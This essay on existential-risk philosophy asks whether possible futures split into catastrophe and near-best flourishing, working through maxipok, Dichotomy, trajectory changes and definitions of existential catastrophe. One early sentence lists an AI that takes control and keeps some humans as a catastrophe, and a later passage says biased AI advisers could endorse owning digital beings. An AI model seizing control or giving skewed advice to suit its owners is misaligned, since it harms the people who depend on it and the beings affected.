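# Is the value of possible futures split between catastrophe and flourishing?

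## What does it mean to call the future all or nothing, and who has said so?

In the study of existential risk, the all-or-nothing view holds that possible futures fall into two groups. Either a catastrophe ends civilisation or cripples it for good, leaving a future worth almost nothing, or humanity avoids such a catastrophe and reaches a future worth nearly as much as any could be. Few likely futures fall between the two. If that is right, and if avoiding catastrophe nearly guarantees a near-best future, then the main way to improve the long-run future is to make catastrophe less likely, and asking what sort of society the survivors will build achieves little. People have chosen causes and charities on roughly this reasoning, often without stating the claim it depends on.

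### Expected value, extinction and catastrophe

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can pay for either a treatment that will certainly save 40 people or an experimental one that has a 50% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The first has an expected value of 40 lives and the second 50. Someone who ranks actions by expected value would pick the experimental treatment, even though it may save nobody.

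Arguments about extinction usually multiply a small probability by a very large stake. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and a typical species lasts roughly a million years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and that descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. If a future of that length is worth having, then lowering the chance of extinction by even one in a thousand has enormous expected value.

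Such a future could be lost through extinction or through any other event that permanently destroys most of the potential for a good future. The term *existential catastrophe* covers both. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists some catastrophes that leave people alive: a global totalitarian regime that never falls, evolutionary pressures that gradually eliminate everything of value, or an AI that takes control and keeps some humans alive, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Humans could also die out without an existential catastrophe if a worthy successor carried on. In this literature, "surviving" therefore means avoiding existential catastrophe, usually within this century.

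### A scale from 0 to 1

The claim that futures bunch near zero or near the top requires a scale with a zero and a top. William MacAskill (2025) defines one in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. The scale measures the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. Near-term extinction scores 0, and a *best feasible future*, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A still better future could in principle score a little above 1, and a future can score below 0 if the bad in it outweighs the good.

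On this scale, a *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 0.9 of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 0.5. These thresholds are only markers, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 gains exactly as much value as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

There is no natural unit for how good a civilisation is, so the values between 0 and 1 are defined by gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. It is worth 0.9 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of a best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction.

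Two people could agree on every fact about what will happen and still value the same future very differently. One example is a future in which ten billion contented people live on Earth until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Someone who thinks that life there is about as good as life can get, and that settling more planets would add little, might prefer this future to any gamble on a better one with more than a 5 per cent risk of extinction, and so rate it at 0.95. Someone who thinks that happiness counts equally wherever it occurs would rate it far below 0.01, because a civilisation spread over billions of planets would hold billions of times as much happiness. Whether futures divide into two groups is therefore a question of ethics as much as of forecasting.

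John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised this way of measuring value for one person's preferences, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to an impartial ranking of prospects as better or worse. It works only if the ranking meets four conditions. Any two prospects must be comparable. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. No outcome can be so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, would decide a comparison. And mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, with the same probability, must not change which side is better. Some reasonable moral views violate one of these conditions, for instance by treating two very different civilisations as incomparable, and the scale does not apply to those views. The ranking also concerns only which prospect is better, so someone can think a gamble better than a sure thing and still think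 it monstrous to take that gamble on behalf of everyone alive.

### Two humps and a valley

On this scale, the all-or-nothing view is a claim about the shape of a graph, with the value of the future along the bottom and the probability of each value shown by the height of the curve. On this view, the curve has two humps, one close to 0 and the other close to some high value, with almost no probability between them. The view also holds that the curve keeps this shape whatever we do, so our actions can move probability from the low hump to the high one, as reducing the risk of nuclear war might, but not into the space between them.

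An average does not show whether the future is all or nothing. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance to a future worth 0 and a 50 per cent chance to a future worth 1, while another is certain of a future worth 0.5. Both have an expected value of 0.5. The first forecaster can raise it only by making the better future more likely, while the second sees no danger of catastrophe and can raise it only by making the surviving civilisation better.

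*Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, plots the value of the future against how well humanity performs. It describes three cases. In the first, extinction and utopia are the only long-run outcomes, so the line stays low, jumps, and then stays high, and doing somewhat better matters only near the jump. Only this case supports a nearly exclusive concern with survival. In the second, extinction is unlikely and value depends smoothly on performance, so every improvement counts. In the third, catastrophe is a serious danger, but the futures that avoid it still differ greatly in value.

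I suspect part of the appeal of the two-humped view comes from thinking about how long the future lasts.

The total value of a civilisation is roughly its duration multiplied by its average quality, as in Ord's framework. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* argues that duration is plausibly all or nothing: either humanity dies out within the next thousand years, or it lasts for billions. Average quality, however, could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best possible. The total value of the long futures would therefore be spread across a wide range rather than clustered at the top.

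A two-humped graph does not by itself favour work on survival either. One commenter on *Past and future trajectory changes* guessed that almost all futures without extinction would still be worth about zero compared with the best. In the commenter's example, our descendants might wrongly insist on staying biological when digital minds could produce the same wellbeing from a thousandth of the resources. On this view the future is about as all-or-nothing as it could be, but avoiding extinction would rarely bring us close to the best outcome.

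### Bostrom and maxipok

The picture owes its influence to an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though that argument does not mention humps. Bostrom began by observing that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took one estimate that a single star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century. Even without digital minds, and with only ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

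Bostrom used this to argue for safety, though it seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Ten million years is one per cent of a billion, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, who want the largest total of wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

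The calculation varies only whether and when colonisation happens, not the quality of the colonists' lives. Bostrom assumed only that the lives would be worth living, and thought this a weak assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. That is enough for comparing speed with safety, but not for comparing safety with quality, because a life barely worth living and a very happy life each count as one worthwhile life. The argument works as if all surviving futures were worth about the same, and Bostrom gave no reason to believe that they are.

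Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) condensed the advice into a rule of thumb called maxipok, meant for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, utilitarian or not. The philosopher Nick Beckstead quotes the rule in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) as "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an outcome is OK if no existential catastrophe happens. Maxipok is a pass-or-fail test, so two futures that both avoid existential catastrophe count the same, even if one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.9.

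### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead accepted that effects on the far future matter most, but doubted that reducing existential risk was the only way to influence it. He pictured the future as a set of graphs over time, for wealth, technology, happiness and so on, and called the whole set the world's development trajectory. Some good deeds only make progress arrive sooner. The light bulb is an example, since somebody would have invented it without Edison. Others, called *trajectory changes*, alter the shape of the graphs. The United States Constitution is an example, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, and it has proved hard to amend. Trajectory changes range from the very small, such as the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin, to the extreme, such as preventing human extinction.

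The objection to the argument for maxipok is that even if the future is astronomically valuable and people can reduce existential risk by a worthwhile amount, doing so may not be the best option, because some other trajectory change might achieve more for the same effort. Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better. But the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, since that also depends on how much effort others are making and how easy it is to make progress. Trajectory changes might also be larger than one millionth. If survival is likely anyway, a change that made every surviving future one per cent better would be worth about as much as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point.

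Beckstead proposed replacing "existential risk" with "trajectory changes" in the argument's last steps. Preventing an existential catastrophe is always a trajectory change, so the new conclusion is at least as plausible as the old one. Beckstead admitted that it is also less focused, and Bostrom criticized this in an e-mail that Beckstead published beneath the post. Bostrom wrote that if one keeps weakening a principle, one arrives at something like "maximize expected good", which is probably correct but perfectly sterile, and that one has to look at the world to get something fruitful.

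Bostrom then said that how useful the concept of existential risk is depends on how far likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad. If a wide range of scenarios were about equally plausible and varied continuously in quality, the concept would be less useful and one would need a more complicated calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds the all-or-nothing defence of maxipok in this passage. Bostrom leaves open whether likely scenarios do fall into these two categories.

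Bostrom offered two reasons to think they might. One is that extinction is "quite dichotomous". The other is that many civilisations, if they are good enough, would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would draw ever closer to the best course open to them and their early faults would stop mattering. The first reason explains only the low hump, so the high one depends entirely on the second, which Bostrom mentioned in half a sentence and did not defend.

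The e-mail also correctly points out that permanent lock-in to a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so maxipok covers many trajectory changes that have nothing to do with extinction. But this definition doesn't show that few futures have intermediate value. A permanent civilisation worth 0.3 counts as a catastrophe because it has lost most of its potential, yet it is far from worthless. One worth 0.6 doesn't count as a catastrophe but still falls well short of the best.

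Further on, Bostrom conceded that a more careful analysis would have to consider outcomes of negative value, and allow that global values and coordination may vary more or less continuously, with corresponding effects on the long-term outcome. Beckstead agreed that the crux was whether advanced civilisations can settle into many different stable states or whether those that last long enough converge on something close to the best. Without high confidence in convergence, he argued, one cannot show from astronomical numbers alone that reducing existential risk beats other ways of changing the trajectory. He thought this favoured broad efforts, such as better education, science and political systems, though he considered the matter far from settled.

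### Asserting the view and reasoning as if it held

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, came close to asserting the view in the discussion that followed Beckstead's post. He described the future as a pass-fail test: either people build a self-improving AI with the right kind of goals, or something happens first that permanently prevents it. He said that maxipok rested on thresholds in real risks as well as on astronomical numbers, and gave the example of the threshold between killing almost everyone and killing the last thousand people too. Beckstead agreed that thresholds matter, but answered that decentralised futures shaped by markets and democracies were realistic possibilities, and that changes in them might be more continuous. *Past and future trajectory changes* drew its extinction-or-utopia graph with Yudkowsky's views about AI in mind.

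More often, people reason as if the view were true. Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked on AI risk, saying that many people who value future generations would conclude, on reflection, that reducing existential risk is the most valuable thing they can do. High stakes support that conclusion only if no other way of influencing the future is nearly as valuable, and Muehlhauser doesn't make that comparison in the quoted remark. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a plain-language summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, calls the assumption implicit. *Beyond Existential Risk* itself describes views of this kind as commonly held, but its evidence is its authors' own experience.

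Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is harder to classify. Its central idea is humanity's longterm potential, meaning what humanity could achieve, which an existential catastrophe destroys. Protecting this potential is worth most if people later use it well, and Ord's strategy gives some reason to hope that they will. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time reflecting on which future would be best, and only then pursue it. This resembles Bostrom's optimal track but adds a procedure. The book therefore relies on the hope that a secure civilisation would do well, but the strategy does not require middling futures to be improbable.

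Ord also considers ways to improve the future besides preventing catastrophe. In his later chapter, he cites *The Precipice* on the possibility that humanity's values get locked in at some stage, in which case improving them now could guide people better for millions of years. He also grants that early actions might decide which of several long-term equilibria a society ends up in. The emphasis in public has still been on danger. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a three-hour interview on the book's release, the segments on natural and man-made risks ran for about eighty minutes, and the one on how the future could go well ran for about sixteen.

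In his 2025 essays, MacAskill challenged the all-or-nothing view. He argued that a surviving civilisation will probably fall far short of the best feasible future, and that improving its prospects deserves roughly as much priority as securing survival. In January 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk* named the all-or-nothing assumption Dichotomy and argued against both it and maxipok.

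## When would the assumption make survival the only thing that counts?

*Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, defines Dichotomy as a claim about the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of that difference over possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Bimodal means having two peaks, so this is the two-humped curve stated formally, with one cluster of futures near zero and another at some high value.

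It takes some algebra and two more premises to derive maxipok from the definition, which doesn't refer to survival.

### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare every action with a baseline, which is what would happen if you simply wasted the time or money you control. Let x be the action and b the baseline. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if you do x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same two quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, the expected value of doing x is Px times Kx, so the gain over the baseline is PxKx − PbKb. That gain splits into two parts:

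(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The left-hand part is the action's *existential impact*, which is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what a surviving future would have been worth without the action. The right-hand part is its *trajectory impact*, which is the change in how good surviving futures are multiplied by the chance of survival.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and surviving futures are worth 0.5 on average. A project that raises the chance to 91% has an existential impact of 0.005. A project that keeps the chance at 90% but raises the average from 0.5 to 0.51 has a trajectory impact of 0.009, nearly twice as much.

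For small changes like these the split is clear enough, but it becomes arbitrary when one action does a lot of both. Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 100% and the value of surviving futures from 0.2 to 0.8. The total gain is 0.7, and the formula assigns 0.1 of it to existential impact and 0.6 to trajectory impact. But the extra survival could just as well be valued at the new level of 0.8, which would make the shares 0.4 and 0.3. The total is the same either way, so the choice doesn't affect how actions rank by total effect, but it can change how they rank by existential impact alone.

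### From Dichotomy to maxipok

One of the extra premises is that people can meaningfully change the probability of the catastrophe cluster. The other is that moving a future within its cluster changes its value very little compared with the difference in value between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call these assumptions fairly innocuous and don't challenge them.

Suppose the low cluster consists of all the existential catastrophes and the high cluster has values around 0.9. Then every future that avoids catastrophe is in the high cluster, whatever we do. Kb and Kx are both averages over that cluster, so they can't differ by more than its width. If the cluster is very narrow, Kx − Kb is close to zero and so is trajectory impact, but cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point still has an existential impact of about 0.009. So any action that does a lot of good must do nearly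 all of it by making catastrophe less likely.

That is roughly what maxipok recommends. The paper's exact version is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the maximum and "close to near-best" 88%.

Suppose the best available existential impact is 0.01. To guarantee that any near-best action has an existential impact above 0.0088, the high cluster would have to be so narrow that no action's trajectory impact is larger than about 0.0001 in either direction. To derive this limit, call it t. The action with the best existential impact might lose t on trajectory, so the best overall impact is at least 0.01 − t. A near-best action achieves at least 90% of that, or 0.009 − 0.9t. At most t of this can come from trajectory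 impact, so its existential impact is at least 0.009 − 1.9t, which is above 0.0088 only if t is below about 0.0001.

On the paper's illustrative figures, survival is all that counts only if no one can change the expected value of the future by more than about one ten-thousandth by making surviving futures better or worse. A cluster running from 0.9 to 1 would look like a sharp peak on most graphs, but it is far too wide to meet this condition. With a 90% chance of survival, moving all the survivors from the bottom of that cluster to the top would gain 0.09, as much as eliminating a 10% risk of catastrophe when survivors are worth 0.9. The premise about movement within clusters is stronger than it looks, because a trajectory change affects nearly all the surviving futures, while a cut in risk affects only the percentage point or so of probability that it moves from catastrophe to survival.

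### The world-government example

MacAskill and Assadi use an example to show how following maxipok can do harm when trajectory impact isn't negligible. Advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

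If we set the value of a surviving future without the world government (Kb) at 1 and ignore other risks, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, or +0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. Forming the government therefore has a net effect of −0.04, but it is still the right choice under maxipok, because a civilisation that loses 5% of its value has not suffered an existential catastrophe.

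The answer doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If surviving futures were worth only 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, the gain and the loss would shrink by the same factor, and the government would still do more harm than good. It would break even if it removed a 1% risk of extinction and reduced the value of future civilisation by 1%. If it removed a 10% risk of extinction, a 5% loss would be well worth accepting.

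Someone who believes in Dichotomy has to say that the case can't arise as described. They could argue that later generations would undo the damage, so the loss wouldn't be permanent. Or they could argue that a government of this kind would ruin nearly everything, in which case creating it would itself be an existential catastrophe and maxipok would count against it. The example assumes that a lasting loss of 5% is possible and doesn't prove it. But if such losses are possible, following maxipok can mean choosing the worse option, because even a modest-looking 5% loss can outweigh a real reduction in the risk of extinction.

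### Two peaks are not enough

People who reason from an all-or-nothing future to the priority of survival usually rely on three separate claims:

- *Two peaks*: the value of the future clusters near zero and near some high value.
- *Survival suffices*: a civilisation that survives almost certainly ends up in the upper peak.
- *Fixed peaks*: nothing we do can move either peak or put a future between them.

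The formal definition of Dichotomy contains two claims, "two peaks" and "fixed peaks". The derivation also assumes "survival suffices" when it treats the lower cluster as the set of catastrophes. If "catastrophe" means extinction, that assumption is a substantial claim about what survivors will do, and it can be false even if the graph still has two peaks.

Here is an invented forecast in which it fails:

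| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 |
| Survival, lower peak | 72% | 0.01 |
| Survival, upper peak | 18% | 0.95 |

This forecast has two sharp peaks and nothing between them, but four in five surviving civilisations end up in the lower one, so the average surviving future is worth only about 0.2. Removing the entire 10% risk of extinction would add about 0.02 to the expected value of the future, assuming that the extra survivors fared like the rest. If every survivor reached the upper peak, it would add 0.095. Raising the share of survivors who reach the upper peak from 20% to 30%, with the risk of extinction unchanged, would add about 0.085. Nobody may know how to do that, and it might be much harder than preventing extinction, but the shape of the graph is not evidence that it is harder.

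*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a distribution rather like this one. One cluster is "non-futures" with almost no value, and another is "great futures", which are all about equally good. There are also "fine" and "bad" futures, in which civilisation continues but the total good or harm is small by comparison, and a small chance of hellish ones. The post argues that getting close to the best accessible future requires many correct decisions, which people are very unlikely to make by chance. Great futures would therefore come from a systematically good decision-making process, which would probably get nearly everything right. Although this distribution has something close to two peaks, the post concludes that avoiding catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient, and it adds a second target, bringing the world under "good reflective governance".

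Fixed peaks can also fail on its own. Suppose every surviving civilisation will settle space under a single treaty, and the current draft would lead to a future worth 0.8. Nobody expects the draft to change, so today's forecast has one peak at 0 for extinction and another at 0.8 for survival. Survival is enough to reach the upper peak. But if a few lawyers could get a clause rewritten and raise the value to 0.85, then with a 90% chance of survival their work would add 0.045, more than the 0.04 gained by cutting the risk of extinction by five percentage points. The forecast doesn't include this possibility because it covers only what people expect to happen. Dichotomy therefore has to hold for every action open to us, and a defender needs an argument about what people can and cannot change as well as a forecast.

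### What counts as a catastrophe

The formula for existential impact treats a catastrophe as worth 0. Whether that is right depends on which events count as catastrophes. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys the possible definitions. The narrowest covers only the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The word "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end all such life. This definition excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, as well as a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild.

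Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Value is measured relative to immediate, painless extinction, so extinction destroys all of it. A large fraction might be 90%, though Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The event must also cause the loss, not merely reveal it. If citizens learn that their dictatorship can never fall, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, not when they learned this.

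Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of the loss of humanity's *potential*, and Greaves tests several meanings of that word. Potential might be the value of the best future still possible. On this reading, humanity loses no potential under a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out, because the best future is still possible. Potential might instead be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. But this definition would not count as existential catastrophes the dictatorships people worry about, which are bad because humanity doesn't act well. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

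*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failing to survive as anything that locks us, in the near term, into a future of near-zero value, and suggests that people often use "existential catastrophe" in this narrower sense. Forethought's summary similarly describes a catastrophe that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would.

These definitions differ over civilisations that survive in poor condition. Suppose the expected value of the future is 0.4 today, and an event then fixes it permanently at a lower or higher level. Whether that event is an existential catastrophe can depend on which definition is used.

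| Definition of existential catastrophe | Fixed at 0.02 | Fixed at 0.15 | Fixed at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
| Lock-in to a near-zero future | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of over half of expected value | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of over half of the value of a best feasible future | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row makes "survival suffices" true by definition. If every future worth less than 0.5 is a catastrophe, then every future that avoids catastrophe is mostly great. If losing even a tenth of the best feasible value counts as a catastrophe, every remaining future is near-best. This conclusion requires no evidence about politics, space settlement or moral psychology, so it is a poor basis for other claims. The definition also doesn't make middling futures any less likely. If probability were spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving a future from 0.49 to 0.51 would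 avert an existential catastrophe, while moving one from 0.51 to 1 would have no value under maxipok.

A broad definition also changes what following maxipok involves. In the invented forecast above, the risk of extinction is 10%. If a permanent future worth 0.01 also counts as an existential catastrophe, the existential risk is 82%, and most of it comes from civilisations that survive but waste their opportunities. Avoiding catastrophe then includes most of what other people would call improving the future, and keeping humanity alive gets no special priority.

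Greaves takes this further with a small model. Let S be some achievement that would make the future far better, where the future without S is still far better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 0.9 with S and 0.02 without it, and S has a 30% chance of happening. The expected value of the future is then about 0.28. Learning that S will not happen would cut it to 0.02, a loss of 93%, so merely failing to achieve S is an existential catastrophe. Achieving S would roughly triple the expected value, which makes it an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. In this model, reducing existential risk and pursuing a wonderful future are the same activity. Greaves adds that one might resist calling a failure an "event", and that the symmetry no longer holds if S is already nearly certain.

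Under the broad definition, the two-part formula also misses some improvements. Raising the value of a permanent future from 0.15 to 0.45 would be a large gain, but if both futures count as catastrophes, the formula values both at 0, and the gain appears in neither existential impact nor trajectory impact. The formula would need a third term for how much an action improves the futures in which catastrophe happens.

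Some of this confusion comes from the vocabulary. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that ideas that began as heuristics became fixed in the field's terms and now steer people away from calculating expected value. "Existential risk" is an example. A speaker can defend the priority of existential risk using the broad definition, which includes bad values and bad institutions, and then recommend projects that address only extinction.

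### A weaker assumption

After MacAskill and Assadi posted a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the term "existential eucatastrophe" with Ord, objected that they were arguing against too strong a version of maxipok (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that maxipok is a heuristic, so it won't always give the right answer and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people could use. The exact version in the paper is a claim about all the highest-stakes decisions, so defending it requires an equally strong form of Dichotomy.

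Cotton-Barratt found this strong Dichotomy rather implausible and guessed that Bostrom would not have supported it either. Bostrom's e-mail to Beckstead supports this guess. In it, Bostrom allowed that some influences on the long-term outcome might vary continuously. He also suggested aiming for a civilisation that one could trust to settle moral uncertainty well and to find acceptable compromises where it couldn't. He called this a "promising convergence point for action", and he would have had little reason to recommend it if he thought survival alone was enough.

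Cotton-Barratt's weaker assumption is that most lock-ins that would predictably make the long-run future worse would leave it less than 10% as good as a future without any such lock-in. If so, most harmful lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt stressed the word "most" and granted an exception that MacAskill and Assadi had raised, a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

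If this is right, a person looking for existential catastrophes will find most of the serious long-term dangers. Suppose there are ten possible harmful lock-ins, each with a 1% chance of happening. Nine would leave 5% of the value of the future and one would leave half. The nine severe ones account for about 94% of the expected loss. But "most" refers to the number of kinds of lock-in, not to their probability. If the mild one had a 20% chance, it would account for more than half of the expected loss. The world government is milder still, leaving 95% of the value, but a few fairly likely arrangements of that sort could matter more than many unlikely disasters.

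The weaker assumption also doesn't specify how good the future would be without a harmful lock-in. If futures without one have an average value of 0.3, then getting from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth as much as getting from 0 to 0.3. Avoiding lock-ins that would destroy nine-tenths of the value achieves only the second gain.

Cotton-Barratt also had a practical complaint. Before giving up maxipok, he would want guidelines for finding something better, as well as a proof that better actions sometimes exist. MacAskill and Assadi suggest reauthorisation clauses in major treaties and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, among other things, but Cotton-Barratt objected that they don't argue that pursuing these would do more good in expectation than following maxipok. His demand is reasonable, and the world-government example can't meet it, because one invented case doesn't show how often a rule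 of thumb goes wrong.

Still, the weaker assumption supports maxipok only in its broad sense. A lock-in that preserves 5% of the value may leave billions of people alive under a bad constitution or with mistaken values, and preventing it would be worth almost as much as preventing an equally likely extinction. Someone who accepts the weaker assumption has good reason to watch for permanent and drastic losses, but no reason yet to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing the others.

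## How can a free and prosperous future still lose most of its possible value?

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), one of the *Better Futures* essays, that a civilisation can be rich, free and happy and still achieve only a small fraction of what it could have. If they are right, a forecast in which most surviving civilisations end up near zero is compatible with the survivors living well. For this argument they assume that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. They leave the question of whether people would make that effort to the next essay.

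### Common-sense utopia

They begin with a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and join any of a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth's wild places have recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

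Many people would say a future like this hardly needs to be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this attitude easygoing liberalism. An easygoing liberal wants people to be able to live the lives they choose, doesn't much mind what they choose, and so thinks wealth and freedom are enough for a mostly-great future.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), their summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse test this intuition with a choice. You can have common-sense utopia for certain, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance that humanity dies out within a few hundred years. They admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, but argue that these intuitions are mistaken.

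Refusing that gamble implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. A future must be worth at least 0.5 to count as mostly-great. Someone could love the idea of common-sense utopia, refuse the gamble without hesitation, and still value that utopia at 0.2.

### Moral catastrophes in the present

Moorhouse and MacAskill's first reason for doubting the intuition is that the world already contains what they call moral catastrophes. By this they mean very large losses of value, which need not be permanent or anyone's fault. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and ranks fixed at birth. Often these wrongs weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims.

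Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present is no exception, and that people with very different moral outlooks should agree. On most religious views, the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. Conservatives point to gambling, drug use and falling marriage rates. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. People who care equally about everyone point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves stress factory farming, which makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. They think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

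These outlooks contradict one another, so they can't all be right about what has gone wrong. But if any one of them is right, the world today is losing a significant part of its possible value, and most people either don't notice or don't agree.

How strongly each of these losses counts as evidence about a rich future depends on its cause. Abundance would probably end most deaths from preventable disease. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an easygoing liberal to a person with chronic pain who is otherwise satisfied with life and has just heard of a cure, and who can reasonably think that life is far from ideal now but about to become nearly ideal. Slavery and the subjugation of women are better evidence for their argument, because they came largely from prevailing moral beliefs, which wealth alone doesn't correct. The same is true of the religious, conservative and anti-abortion complaints,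 which greater wealth might even make worse.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the list consists mostly of outlooks with a grievance against the modern world, so it underrepresents people who are content with it, who seldom start movements. Second, a future could lose "a significant fraction" of possible value and still keep 60% of it, which would be mostly great. To show that a free and prosperous future could lose nearly everything, Moorhouse and MacAskill need to identify particular errors that are both large and likely to survive prosperity.

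### Four errors that prosperity would not correct

**The number of people.** Common-sense utopia is small. If the value of happy lives adds up, a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation that stays in one solar system. Scale alone isn't enough, because theories in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, rank large futures differently. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing. *Critical-level views* count only wellbeing above some positive level and subtract any shortfall below it. *Variable-value views* combine total and average wellbeing.

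Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the larger population is five times better. On a critical-level view that sets the level at 10, the larger population is worse than having nobody, because every life in it falls 5 below that level. A civilisation that used the wrong theory to choose between them would either lose most of the available value or do harm.

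The length of lives raises the same problem. If living ten times as long makes a life less than ten times as good, on the total view a few extremely long lives waste resources that could have supported many shorter ones. But on a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very brief digital lives could have negative value.

The inhabitants of a small utopia could easily miss this error, because a larger society wouldn't make any of them better off and the people who could have existed aren't there to object.

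Future computers may run digital beings whose welfare matters morally, and these beings could greatly outnumber humans. If people own them as they now own software, the digital beings may live much worse lives than they could have, even if they don't suffer. Owning them might also be wrong in itself, however much they enjoy their work. And if death is bad in itself, switching them off or heavily altering them would cause that harm on an enormous scale.

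Giving digital beings full rights could also be an error, so neither policy is safe on every reasonable moral view. Digital populations can grow much faster than human ones, so with equal votes they would soon form a large majority and control most of society. If human values have some special importance, that could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

The human inhabitants might never feel that anything was wrong, because cheap and willing digital labour would help make them prosperous. They would also have a motive to believe their workers are mere tools, and biased training could lead their AI advisers to agree. The digital beings might not complain if their makers had designed them to be satisfied. Even if some people saw the mistake, a majority that profited from it could outvote them.

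**The theory of wellbeing.** Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it depends only on how good a person's experiences are. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfaction theorists think people do well when they get what they want. At present the choice between them seldom matters in practice, because money, education and better health usually make a life better on all three accounts.

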